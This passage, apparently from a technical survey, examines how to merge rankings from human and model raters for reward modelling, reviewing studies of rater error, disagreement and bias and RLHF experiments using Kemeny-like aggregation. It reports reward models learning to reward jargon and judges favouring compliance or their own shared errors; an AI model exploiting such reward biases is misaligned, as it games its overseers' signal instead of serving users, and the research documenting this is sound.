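In *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information*, Steyvers, Lee and colleagues fitted the Mallows model directly to people's errors. They asked 78 students to order 17 lists of ten items, such as US presidents by date and rivers by length. Their version of the model allows for some students guessing at random and estimates which ones did. It comes close to finding the Kemeny ranking of the other students' answers. They also fitted a Thurstone model that allows for guessing.

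| Source of the ranking | Average number of pairs reversed, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Average student | 13.3 |
| Most frequent ranking | 9.67 |
| Best student over all tasks | 7.8 |
| Borda's rule | 7.47 |
| Thurstone model with guessing | 7.29 |
| Mallows model with guessing | 7.29 |

Merging the rankings helped far more than choosing between the better methods. The Mallows model beat Borda's rule on seven lists, lost on seven and tied on three. The two methods differed more on some individual lists. The model put 7 pairs of the Ten Commandments in the wrong order, compared with 12 for Borda's rule, but on Super Bowl appearances it got 15 pairs wrong, compared with 10.

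Without the allowance for guessing, the model fits badly because the students varied much more in accuracy than a single φ allows. When they ranked ten presidents, they put an average of 7.5 pairs in the wrong order. A Mallows model centred on the correct order, with φ chosen to match this average, predicts that about one student in 340 will rank all ten correctly, but 5 of the 78 did. It also predicts a standard deviation of 3.4 in the number of misordered pairs, but one student misordered 26 pairs and another 28.

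On the Ten Commandments, the students' distances from the group's ranking formed two clusters, one centred on 22 pairs, close to the 22.5 expected from random guessing. One student ordered US states with 42 of the 45 pairs reversed, apparently because they knew the geography but sorted in the wrong direction. With φ below 1, the Mallows model assigns this ranking a lower probability than a random order, even though it contains a lot of information.

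Errors also depended on the items. Nearly every student knew that Maine was the easternmost state on the list, but many mixed up the central ones. The Mallows model can't reproduce this pattern, even with a separate φ for each person.

In *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024) fitted Mallows and Plackett–Luce models to online workers' rankings for questions with known answers. They assumed one true ranking and groups of workers who differed in accuracy. Three groups (experts, non-experts and a large intermediate group) explained the data better than two, although adding a group always gives a model more freedom to fit. Still, the result, like the students' uneven knowledge, contradicts the assumption that raters are equally skilled.

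### Estimating expertise from the rankings

Lee, Steyvers and Miller (2014), in *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings*, extended the Thurstone model to give each person a separate level of noise. They applied it to 23 sets of rankings, including those of the 78 students. The longest list had the 44 US presidencies, and in four tasks people made predictions, such as the final order of the 32 teams in the National Football League.

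The model estimated each person's expertise without using the correct order, and on almost every task the estimates correlated strongly with actual accuracy. Many of the correlations exceeded 0.90, and the lowest was 0.47, for ranking materials by hardness. This supports the idea behind weighted Kemeny, that a developer can estimate raters' skill from their agreement with one another.

The benefit to the merged ranking was smaller. Both the model and Borda's rule typically beat 80% to 90% of the participants. The model usually did better than Borda's rule, but Lee and colleagues call the evidence "far from definitive". They did not test Kemeny's rule. *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity* (2019) presents a simpler method that weights workers by how close their answers are on average to everyone else's. It works with any voting rule and improved accuracy on real and simulated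 data.

Both methods can still produce a wrong ranking when raters make the same mistake. Lee and colleagues suggest that some people predicting basketball results may have ranked teams by city size or by how familiar the name was.

### When most people are wrong

One remedy for widespread mistakes is to also ask raters what others will answer. Suppose 60% of raters name Sydney as Australia's capital and 40% name Canberra. Those who say Sydney expect 10% of raters to say Canberra, while those who say Canberra expect 30% because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction for Canberra is 18%. The "surprisingly popular" method chooses Canberra because its actual share, 40%, is well above that prediction.

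In *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) tested a version for rankings with 1,152 online workers. The workers ranked four or five items at a time, ordering countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Most also predicted how others would answer. The researchers then combined the answers into a ranking of 50 or 36 items and measured its correlation with the correct ranking (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated).

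Workers ranked four items and predicted the most common ranking. Copeland's rule produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.13 with the correct ranking when it used votes alone, and 0.54 when it also used the predictions. Maximin's correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.62. The researchers did not test Kemeny's rule, but because it uses only votes, it can't recover a true order that the majority gets wrong.

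The low scores for votes alone reflect sparse comparisons as well as majority error. For each kind of question and subject, the workers saw only ten different sets of four, which cover at most 60 of the 1,225 pairs among 50 items. Much of the difficulty was therefore in joining short rankings into a long one, and the gap between Copeland's rule and maximin suggests that the joining method mattered. A developer who merges several complete rankings of the same four answers doesn't have this problem.

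### Simulated judges

Simulations can show how much Kemeny's rule depends on equally difficult pairs. Truchon and Gordon (2007), in *Statistical Comparison of Aggregation Rules for Votes*, asked which rule the International Skating Union should use to combine judges' rankings. They simulated panels of three or nine judges ranking between 3 and 20 skaters. The judges follow Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon's noise model, with this chance of judging correctly two skaters who are j places apart in the true order:

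$$p(j) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta(j-1)\big).$$

When β = 0, the votes follow the Mallows model. The researchers measured the average loss from reversed pairs, using several loss functions that mostly gave more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. A tie between two skaters counted as half a reversed pair. The table shows which rule had the lower average loss when loss was proportional to the number of mistakes.

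| Chance of judging correctly skaters 1, 2 and 3 places apart | Nine judges | Three judges |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, 75%, 75% | Kemeny | not simulated |
| 73%, 79%, 83% | Kemeny | not simulated |
| 75%, 88%, 95% | Borda | Kemeny with 3 to 5 skaters, Borda with 6 or more |

Kemeny's rule thus did better than Borda's when the departure from equal difficulty was moderate, and with small panels ranking short lists it did better even when the departure was large. Many of the mistakes under Borda's rule were ties, which counted as half-mistakes. If two judges rank abc and one ranks bca, Borda's rule gives a and b four points each, while Kemeny's returns abc. When the loss function squared the mistakes, these ties counted for less and Borda's rule did better.

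The differences between the rules were sometimes small. In the steepest case in the table, with nine judges and six skaters, every rule's average loss was between about 0.40 and 0.46. The skating union's 1998 rule, which orders skaters by majority wins and breaks ties by Borda's rule, performed almost the same as Kemeny's throughout. When judges ordered about 90% of pairs correctly, almost every rule returned the true order more than 99% of the time.

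Truchon and Gordon also tried the maximum-likelihood rule for this noise model. It almost always had the lowest loss when α and β were correct, but wrong values could eliminate that advantage. In the table's moderate case, where the true β is 0.3, setting it to 0.5 gave worse results than Kemeny's rule, which in effect sets it to 0. A developer who knows only that difficulty varies somewhat may get better results by ignoring the variation than by guessing its size.

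In simulations by Mao and colleagues, Borda's rule did as well as the Thurstone model when errors depended on the gap in quality between items, but on the workers' real rankings, neither Borda's rule nor Kemeny's was clearly better than the other.

### Recovering a ranking from Mallows votes

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, study how to rank AI agents from their results on many tasks. They generated 1,000 sets of 50 rankings of eight agents from the Mallows model and computed the Kemeny ranking of each set. With φ = 0.3 (p = 0.77), the Kemeny ranking matched the true ranking every time. With φ = 0.6 (p = 0.625), the true ranking had the smallest total distance to the 50 rankings, or tied for it, in 82.2% of the sets. On average, the Kemeny ranking differed from the true ranking on about 0.14 of the 28 pairs.

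The theory predicts this result. With p = 0.625, a majority of 50 raters reverses a given pair of neighbours 2.6% of the time. Eight agents have seven neighbouring pairs, so about 18% of sets should contain such a majority. In the experiment, the true ranking did not have the smallest total in 17.8% of sets. This confirms that Kemeny's rule works with 50 rankings from the Mallows model, but it can't show that rankings from real raters or real tasks follow that model.

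The paper also ranks eight agents by their scores on 57 Atari games. The true order is unknown, so Lanctot and colleagues used the agents' Kemeny ranking across the games as the correct answer. The most accurate method on this test, Soft Condorcet Optimization, adjusts agents' ratings to minimise a smoothed version of the Kendall tau distance. Its success shows that it approximates the Kemeny ranking well from limited data, but a different choice of correct answer could have favoured a different method.

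### Choosing which pairs to compare

In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated comparisons of 100 items with known values. The simulated raters were more likely to choose the better item when the gap in value was large, and they could declare a tie. The researchers measured the correlation between estimated and true values, with budgets of 500 to 20,000 comparisons.

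The choice of pairs made a large difference. Swiss InfoGain, which pairs items whose comparison is hardest to predict from earlier results, was the best method for most budgets. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs took more than 17,500 to outperform it. For the largest budgets, the best method was to compare every item with every other and count wins, which amounts to Borda's rule.

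The study did not include Kemeny's rule, and its design suits one long list better than many short ones. Four answers to a prompt form six pairs, so a developer can collect a judgement on each one. A list of 100 items has 4,950 pairs, so the choice of which to leave out matters much more.

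## What preference datasets show about raters

Researchers who asked people to rank puzzles could count the mistakes people made, but most AI answers have no known correct order. Researchers can still use preference data to test three assumptions behind the statistical argument for Kemeny's rule: that raters err independently, that their disagreements are errors, and that they are equally skilled.

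### Changing one feature at a time

Raters who often choose the longer of two answers may be biased toward length, or they may be choosing the more informative answer. Controlled edits, such as padding an answer without adding content, can distinguish these explanations.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such edits for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They prepared 100 pairs of answers for each feature.

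1. A language model answered a question.
2. The model rewrote the answer to add the feature, for example by padding it with redundant phrases.
3. The model rewrote the padded answer to take the feature out again.
4. Three people compared the answers from steps 2 and 3.

Rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, such as by smoothing its wording. If raters compared the padded answer with the original, they might react to those changes instead of the length. Step 3 puts both answers through a rewrite, so most of the unintended changes affect both.

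The researchers recruited 300 online workers for each of four of the features. Judging vagueness required knowledge of language-processing research, so three of the researchers did it themselves. The table compares the majority's choices with those of four public reward models, leaving out pairs on which the raters tied.

| Feature added | Majority preferred the edited answer | Reward models preferred it | All three raters agreed |
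|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 90% | 90% | 42% |
| Agreement with the user | about 50% | slightly less often than people | 22% |
| Length | 34% | 60% | 16% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% | 32% |

Raters clearly share a liking for lists. Whether it is a bias depends on what the developer wants, since lists can be easier to read. The edits show that formatting alone changes people's choices, but not that raters are wrong to care about it.

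Most majorities chose the shorter answer, but all three raters agreed about length less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from coin tosses. Ties declared by some raters may partly explain the low agreement. Either way, the majority votes on length are weak evidence, and some of the conflict between people and reward models on these pairs is probably noise in the human votes.

The results for jargon show why controlled edits are necessary. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 ordinary comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54% of the time, compared with 21% in the controlled test. The two groups of raters were different, but a likely reason for the gap is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with real expertise. A reward model trained on such comparisons can learn to reward the jargon itself,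 a bias that the raters don't have and that merging their rankings more accurately would not remove.

As a remedy, the researchers tested adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Training on such pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the reward models' preference for jargon from 48% to about 23%, close to the human rate, with little loss on a general benchmark.

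### Preferences that differ between crowds

Controlled edits can test only the features that researchers think of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues automatically searched seven preference datasets for features, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They trained a small neural network on each dataset to describe the difference between two answers using a few of 32 possible features. They then used a language model to put each feature into words, and a regression to estimate how the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

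| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 points |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refusing the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 points |
| Reddit | A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 points |

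LMArena is a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues used. For PRISM and Community Alignment, researchers recruited people from several countries and asked them to talk to AI models about their values.

Raters in several datasets preferred formatted answers, which agrees with the controlled test. Their attitude to confidence depended more on the setting. Reddit users rewarded definitive answers, while PRISM's participants, who often discussed subjects like abortion and religion, marked down both definitive opinions and answers that declined to take any position. Jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF and PRISM. A critical stance helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment.

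Raters recruited in the same way can share a preference that raters from another source don't have. Pooling raters from several sources will reduce the effect of some of these shared preferences, but the merged ranking will then depend on how many raters came from each source.

These figures are correlations, and some are misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the user's request. A reward model could still learn to penalise it even where it is relevant.

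LMArena's visitors voted against refusals even when the other answer was unsafe, so more votes from the same visitors would not have corrected the labels. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest cases. Training on the revised labels raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 9% to 46% (guessing would give 25%).

### Why raters disagree

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets, which provide the most direct evidence on whether disagreement between raters is error. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers and either declared a tie or chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters per pair scored both answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5.

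The researchers called a pair contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one had a strong preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Counting near-misses as partial agreement, Cohen's kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

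The amount of disagreement doesn't show that raters have different preferences. If four raters err independently and each orders a pair correctly 84% of the time, at least one will dissent on about half of all pairs. Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested examples from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more examples from each dataset and agreed moderately well on the categories (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

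| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
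| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a disagreement over one pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater mistakes.

The "errors" row counts pairs in which an AI answer contained a mistake, such as an invented fact. It doesn't measure how often raters were wrong, because some may have missed the mistake while others noticed it but thought it unimportant. A careless rater could also have caused a disagreement that looks like a difference in taste. The samples are small, so even with 100 examples the shares of 14% and 24% could be off by 7 or 8 points through chance alone.

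A true ranking seems unlikely to settle most of these cases, because users want different things. Some users asking whether to buy a gold or a silver necklace want a short answer, while others want a list of considerations. Clearer guidelines on how much detail to reward could reduce the disagreement among raters. For prompts with two reasonable readings, the developer would have to tell raters which reading to use, or reward answers that ask the user which one they meant.

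### How reward models score contested pairs

If raters are nearly evenly split, a reward model should give the two answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on each dataset and scoring 500 new pairs. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. This chance is 50% if the gap carries no information about whether raters agree.

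| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, one majority label per pair | 46% | 48% |
| Bradley–Terry, every rater's vote | 44% | 49% |
| Mean and variance for each answer | 62% | 58% |
| Probabilities of the five helpfulness scores | not tested | 65% |

The ordinary reward models scored pairs that raters disagreed on as decisively as pairs they agreed on. Two larger public models did no better on MultiPref, at 49% and 40%.

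The first row is unsurprising because majority labels don't record the size of the majority. Training on every vote made the model less decisive in general, although it keeps the size of the majority and, with enough data, should produce smaller gaps on contested pairs. The average predicted chance that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer fell from 79% to 67% on agreed MultiPref pairs and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most raters considered tied. Keeping every vote was therefore not enough for the model to predict which new pairs would divide people.

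The model in the third row resembles one by Siththaranjan and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues also used the raters' ties and preference strengths, and they allowed the two answers' scores to be correlated. Their model predicted individual raters' choices as accurately as Bradley–Terry, at 66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. Their implementation of the earlier method reached 53% and 57%.

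Language models that act as judges also failed to reflect disagreement among raters. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner for 74% of the pairs that raters disagreed about and 73% of those they agreed on. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Such a judge penalises a model for following a consistent policy, such as refusing whenever some users would consider the request unsafe.

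### Asking the same rater again

Repeated judgements can show how much of raters' disagreement is random. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who repeated comparisons after three days chose the same answer 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, we would expect this rate if each participant had a favourite in every pair and chose it 80% of the time. Participants who had first called an answer "much better" chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), and those who had called it "slightly better" did so in 17 of 29 (59%). With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with close pairs being harder to judge, an effect the Mallows model leaves out.

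Experts who judge answers in their own field may be more consistent. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform that compares AI answers to questions about scientific literature, researchers judged some pairs again after at least two weeks, and their preferences remained stable.

Raters can also be inconsistent when their own taste shouldn't matter. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were and later rated the same pairs in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases.

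In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched existing data for cases in which one person had happened to score two nearly identical exchanges. PRISM, which uses a 100-point scale, contains 683 such cases, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

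The researchers examined 44 large differences on exactly identical exchanges. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion and 14 to people forming an opinion on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer was balanced or evasive. Some of these differences may also have arisen because PRISM's participants scored several answers side by side at the start of a conversation, and a greeting may deserve a lower score next to a better one. Kemeny's rule uses only the order of the answers, which can stay the same even if all the scores change.

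A rater's judgment can also depend on how a prompt is worded. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One person rated a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Some of this link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale, because a rater who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent raters also changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

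Other disagreements last. The Community Alignment dataset records who made each judgement, and its raters made a median of 67 comparisons each, so researchers can look for each rater's habits across prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that raters were told to follow their own preferences, values and interests instead of an external standard.

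Movva and colleagues found that formatting divided these raters more than any other feature. Most strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Someone who keeps choosing paragraphs while most others choose lists is not making random errors, but the Mallows model would still treat many of those choices as errors.

After the model learned each person's attitude to paragraphs from 16 conversations, it ranked that person's preferred answers above the rejected ones only about one percentage point more often. Other lasting differences between raters may explain more of their disagreement, but this result gives no reason to think that a few simple tastes explain most of it.

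A reward model can also learn patterns that come from how a dataset was collected rather than from raters' lasting preferences. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on 25 overlapping samples of PRISM and of the English part of Community Alignment, leaving out different people each time. The Community Alignment models predicted the choices of people with at most a secondary education much less accurately when those people were left out of training. Nearly all these people had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or choice of topics that would explain the result.

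### Experts and other raters

Trained raters and members of the public can judge the same answers quite differently. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared highly educated, specially trained staff with a group from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers on subjects including general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could rate the two answers in a pair as equal. The trained group agreed with GPT-4's judgements 64% of the time and the public group 44%. However, GPT-4's judgements were not reliably correct, and the trained staff may have shared some of its preferences.

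Novices can also differ from experts through a shared bias. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared online workers with trained experts on 21 aspects of empathic replies. Kappa between the two groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. The workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 aspects. This generosity would not affect rankings if it raised every reply's score equally, but it would if workers were more generous to some kinds of reply than to others.

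Experts also disagree, more on some questions than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 AI replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on how much it offered a new way of seeing the problem, and 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user's position. An expert's weight in a merged ranking should therefore depend on what the expert is judging.

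Online workers can disagree so much that a model predicts their average rating better than a typical worker does. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support users' control over their own decisions, 468 workers rated 900 answers, and each answer received about five ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a typical worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.58 with the workers' average. o3 could have learned the workers' average taste without being better at judging quality. However, when the researchers checked disagreements by hand, they tended to agree with o3, and they suggested that workers might lack knowledge or time.

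The choice of raters matters more when the subject is difficult, but comparisons across subjects are hard to interpret. The three researchers who judged vagueness for Bharadwaj and colleagues agreed unanimously on 57% of pairs, a higher rate than online workers reached on any other feature. The researchers may have agreed more often because they knew the subject or because they knew what the experiment was testing.

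A developer can't learn from contested pairs how often raters miss errors in long or technical answers. Zhang and colleagues say that errors can be difficult to detect, and that a person's view of whether an answer is correct almost always matches their view of its overall quality. A rater who overlooks an invented citation will therefore probably overrate the answer. Zhang and colleagues sampled only pairs that raters disagreed about, and raters might well have agreed about an answer if none of them noticed the invented citation.

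### Model judges make the same mistakes

Replacing people with language models doesn't make the errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, so by the effective-number formula the ten count as about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among accurate frontier models, even from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, an apparently significant difference between two systems disappeared after allowing for shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows one way shared errors affect judging. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from its own provider. Using a different kind of judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric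 Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built for making decisions. High agreement can therefore make a panel of models look more reliable than it is. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two models gave the same verdict on 82% of comparisons between research proposals, while two people did so on 44%. Most of the human disagreements involved ties, though, and the people directly contradicted each other on only 10% of comparisons, against 7% for the models.

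### Few shared rankings and no correct order

To test the Mallows model on AI answers, researchers need several people's rankings of the same three or more answers. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several raters but only two answers per comparison, so researchers can't use them to check how a ranking's probability falls with its distance from the central ranking, or how often majority preferences form cycles.

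PRISM's participants scored nearly four answers on average at the start of each conversation, which usually gives a full ranking, but each person judged answers in their own conversation. Community Alignment offers four answers at a time, but the version Verhoeven and colleagues used has only three pairs per set. A full ranking would give six, so the data seem to record just the favourite. The Habermas Machine data fit the theory better because several people ranked the same statements, but those statements express a group's opinions and have no correct order.

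When each pair has few raters, it is also hard to tell agreement from chance. If 60% of all potential raters prefer an answer, four raters chosen at random will still be unanimous about 16% of the time. Some of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues counted as agreed would therefore be contested with more raters, which limits how well any reward model could do on their test. Published data can also make agreement look more common than it was. HelpSteer2's original release, for example, left out the pairs with high disagreement.

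More raters and full rankings would solve these problems, but they would not guarantee a correct order. Judgements alone can't separate an answer's quality from an error that all the judges share, as Afrin and Shihab proved for numerical scores. If all four MultiPref raters overlook the same invented citation and prefer the answer that contains it, the dataset records a unanimous preference.

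## Training runs that use aggregated rankings

A more accurate merged ranking helps a developer only if training on it produces a better model. Several projects have trained models on merged judgements of the same answers. In nearly all of them, the judges were language models, which can rank the same answers many times at little cost. The results may therefore not apply to human raters.

### Rewards from repeated comparisons

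A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers, writes out a comparison and names the better one. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, which a comparison doesn't supply. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) get that number from a ranking. Their method, ranking-based reward construction, works as follows for each prompt.

1. The language model being trained writes eight answers.
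2. The reward model compares each of the 28 pairs eight times. Its votes become weights on a graph with an arrow for each preference.
3. A greedy procedure takes the pair with the most lopsided vote and fixes its order, along with any order that follows from those already fixed. It then moves to the most lopsided undecided pair, until all eight answers are in one ranking.
4. Each answer earns a reward of 0.1 for every answer ranked below it, so the rewards run from 0.7 down to 0.
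5. The training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more probable.

Step 3 is ranked pairs, the rule OpenAssistant used, though Wang and colleagues present it as an approximation to Kemeny's rule. The two rules can return different rankings when there are four or more answers. Wang and colleagues had little need to approximate, since eight answers have only 40,320 possible orders.

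The paper argues that differences in reward should be proportional to differences in quality. A complete ranking can't do this because it always produces the same eight rewards. After step 5 the best answer gets +1.53 and the worst −1.53, whether the eight answers are nearly identical or very different.

Wang and colleagues trained their reward models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, then used the reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the Llama model's scores on AlpacaEval2. Each score is the percentage of 805 prompts, adjusted for answer length, on which a judge model prefers the Llama model's answer to one from an older GPT-4 model. The two columns are for reward models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

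| Source of the reward | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from an ordinary reward model | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Probability of beating one reference answer | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Wins against the other sampled answers | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| The same, with eight votes per pair and cycle removal | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| Wins against eight fixed answers | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| The same, with eight votes per pair | 37.5 | 41.3 |

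Most of the improvement came from comparing the sampled answers with one another. The method in the second row reached only 32.8 with the 3B model when it used as many comparisons as the method in the third row, so extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. Voting and cycle removal together added 1.4 and 1.3 points.

Those last gains are small. With 805 prompts, a score near 38 has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and Wang and colleagues report no error bars. But across five benchmarks and two language models, voting with cycle removal raised 28 of 30 scores. One of the two exceptions fell from 8.8 to 8.2 on Arena-Hard, a difference equivalent to 3 of its 500 prompts. The 30 scores come from six pairs of trained models, so they are not 30 independent results.

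### How much cycle removal contributed

The main experiments added voting and cycle removal at the same time. When tested separately in an appendix, cycle removal raised AlpacaEval2 scores by 0.6 points with the 3B reward model and 1.9 with the 8B one. It raised scores on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, by 1.3 and 1.5 points.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results. If the appendix used the same settings as the table, voting without cycle removal would have lowered the 8B score from 38.7 to 38.1. But the method that uses fixed answers has no cycle-removal step, so the gains of 1.7 and 1.9 points in the last two rows of the table come from voting alone. Random variation between training runs may therefore be about as large as the effect of cycle removal.

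The appendix doesn't test Kemeny's rule either. Without cycle removal, an answer's reward depends on its number of wins, as in Copeland's rule, so the test compares ranked pairs with that rule. The two differ mainly in how they treat conflicts. If the top three answers beat one another in a cycle and each beats the other five, Copeland's rule gives all three a reward of 0.6 for their six wins, while ranked pairs gives them 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. These different rewards help training only if the vote margins show which of the three is best.

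The method without cycle removal had the highest score in the table, 41.3. It also used more than twice as many comparisons, 64 pairs instead of 28, because it compared each of eight answers with eight fixed ones.

### What eight votes from one model can establish

Repeated samples from one reward model are independent given the two answers and all have the same accuracy, two assumptions of the statistical argument that human raters satisfy less well. But the samples reveal the order that the model produces most often, whether or not it is correct.

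If a reward model picks the longer, worse answer of a pair in 70% of samples, a majority of eight samples will pick that answer 81% of the time, tie 14% of the time, and pick the better answer 6% of the time. Voting reduces the randomness in the model's judgements but not its biases. The judge on AlpacaEval2 is also a language model, so it may share some of those biases.

### Removing cycles from several models' judgements

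Using different models as judges can reduce this problem, as long as they don't share a bias. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had three small models compare ten answers to each question and combined their votes into one graph. They then deleted arrows to break every cycle, trying to remove as little total weight as possible. Finding the exact minimum is the same problem as finding the Kemeny ranking, but they used a fast approximation.

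Cycles were common even with a single strong judge. GPT-4o's comparisons of ten answers contained at least one cycle on 64% of programming questions and 38% of mathematics questions. Even a judge that ordered each of the 45 pairs correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a cycle on about 66% of questions.

Hu and colleagues then scored the top-ranked answers on five benchmarks, several of which have known correct answers. The average score was 53.7 with a majority vote among the judges, 54.9 with the combined graph, and 56.1 after cycle removal. Removing cycles raised the score on all five benchmarks, by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

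The version without cycle removal may have been a weak comparison. The method ranks each answer by how many others it can reach along the graph's arrows, and breaks ties alphabetically. In a cycle of three, each answer can reach the other two, so all three tie. If Hu and colleagues ranked the uncleaned graph the same way, they would have ordered such answers by their labels. Counting votes, as Borda's rule does, would have been a fairer comparison.

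The method provably recovers the correct order with high probability if judges err independently on less than half of pairs. With ten strictly ordered answers, though, the bound guarantees nothing for fewer than 36 judges, even if the judges never err, and the experiment used three.

Hu and colleagues also use the method to choose training data, keeping the top-ranked answer to each instruction. Because training uses only that answer, the choice of aggregation rule matters only when it changes which answer ranks first.

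### A consensus that can overrule every judge

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) merged whole rankings from four models made by different companies to train a reward model meant to follow any written principle, such as preferring concise answers. For each prompt and principle, the four models scored the candidate answers from 1 to 5 and ranked them.

The merging procedure searches each judge's ranking for the longest sequence of answers in which at least three of the four judges support every step. It keeps the longest sequence found for any judge, then adds the remaining answers at the bottom, in that judge's order.

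The last step can produce bad rankings. Suppose two judges rank abcd and two rank bacd, with no tied scores. The judges split evenly over a and b, so no sequence can contain both. The published pseudocode selects acd and then appends b, which gives acdb. All four judges put b above c and d, so acdb violates Pareto optimality. It contradicts ten of the judges' pairwise preferences, while the two Kemeny rankings, abcd and bacd, contradict only two each.

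The resulting dataset had about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs. The trained model scored 86.4% on RM-Bench, an existing test of reward models, and 81.9% on a new benchmark for following principles. Yu and colleagues used the same merging procedure to produce that benchmark's correct rankings, but two people had to check and accept each one.

None of their tests replaced the merging procedure with Kemeny's rule or a single judge's ranking. When they split the ranked lists into pairs before training, accuracy on the new benchmark fell from 81.9% to 73.2%. This is a reason to keep rankings whole when a generative reward model can read a whole list, but it doesn't show how best to merge them.

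### Keeping only the prompts on which rankings agree

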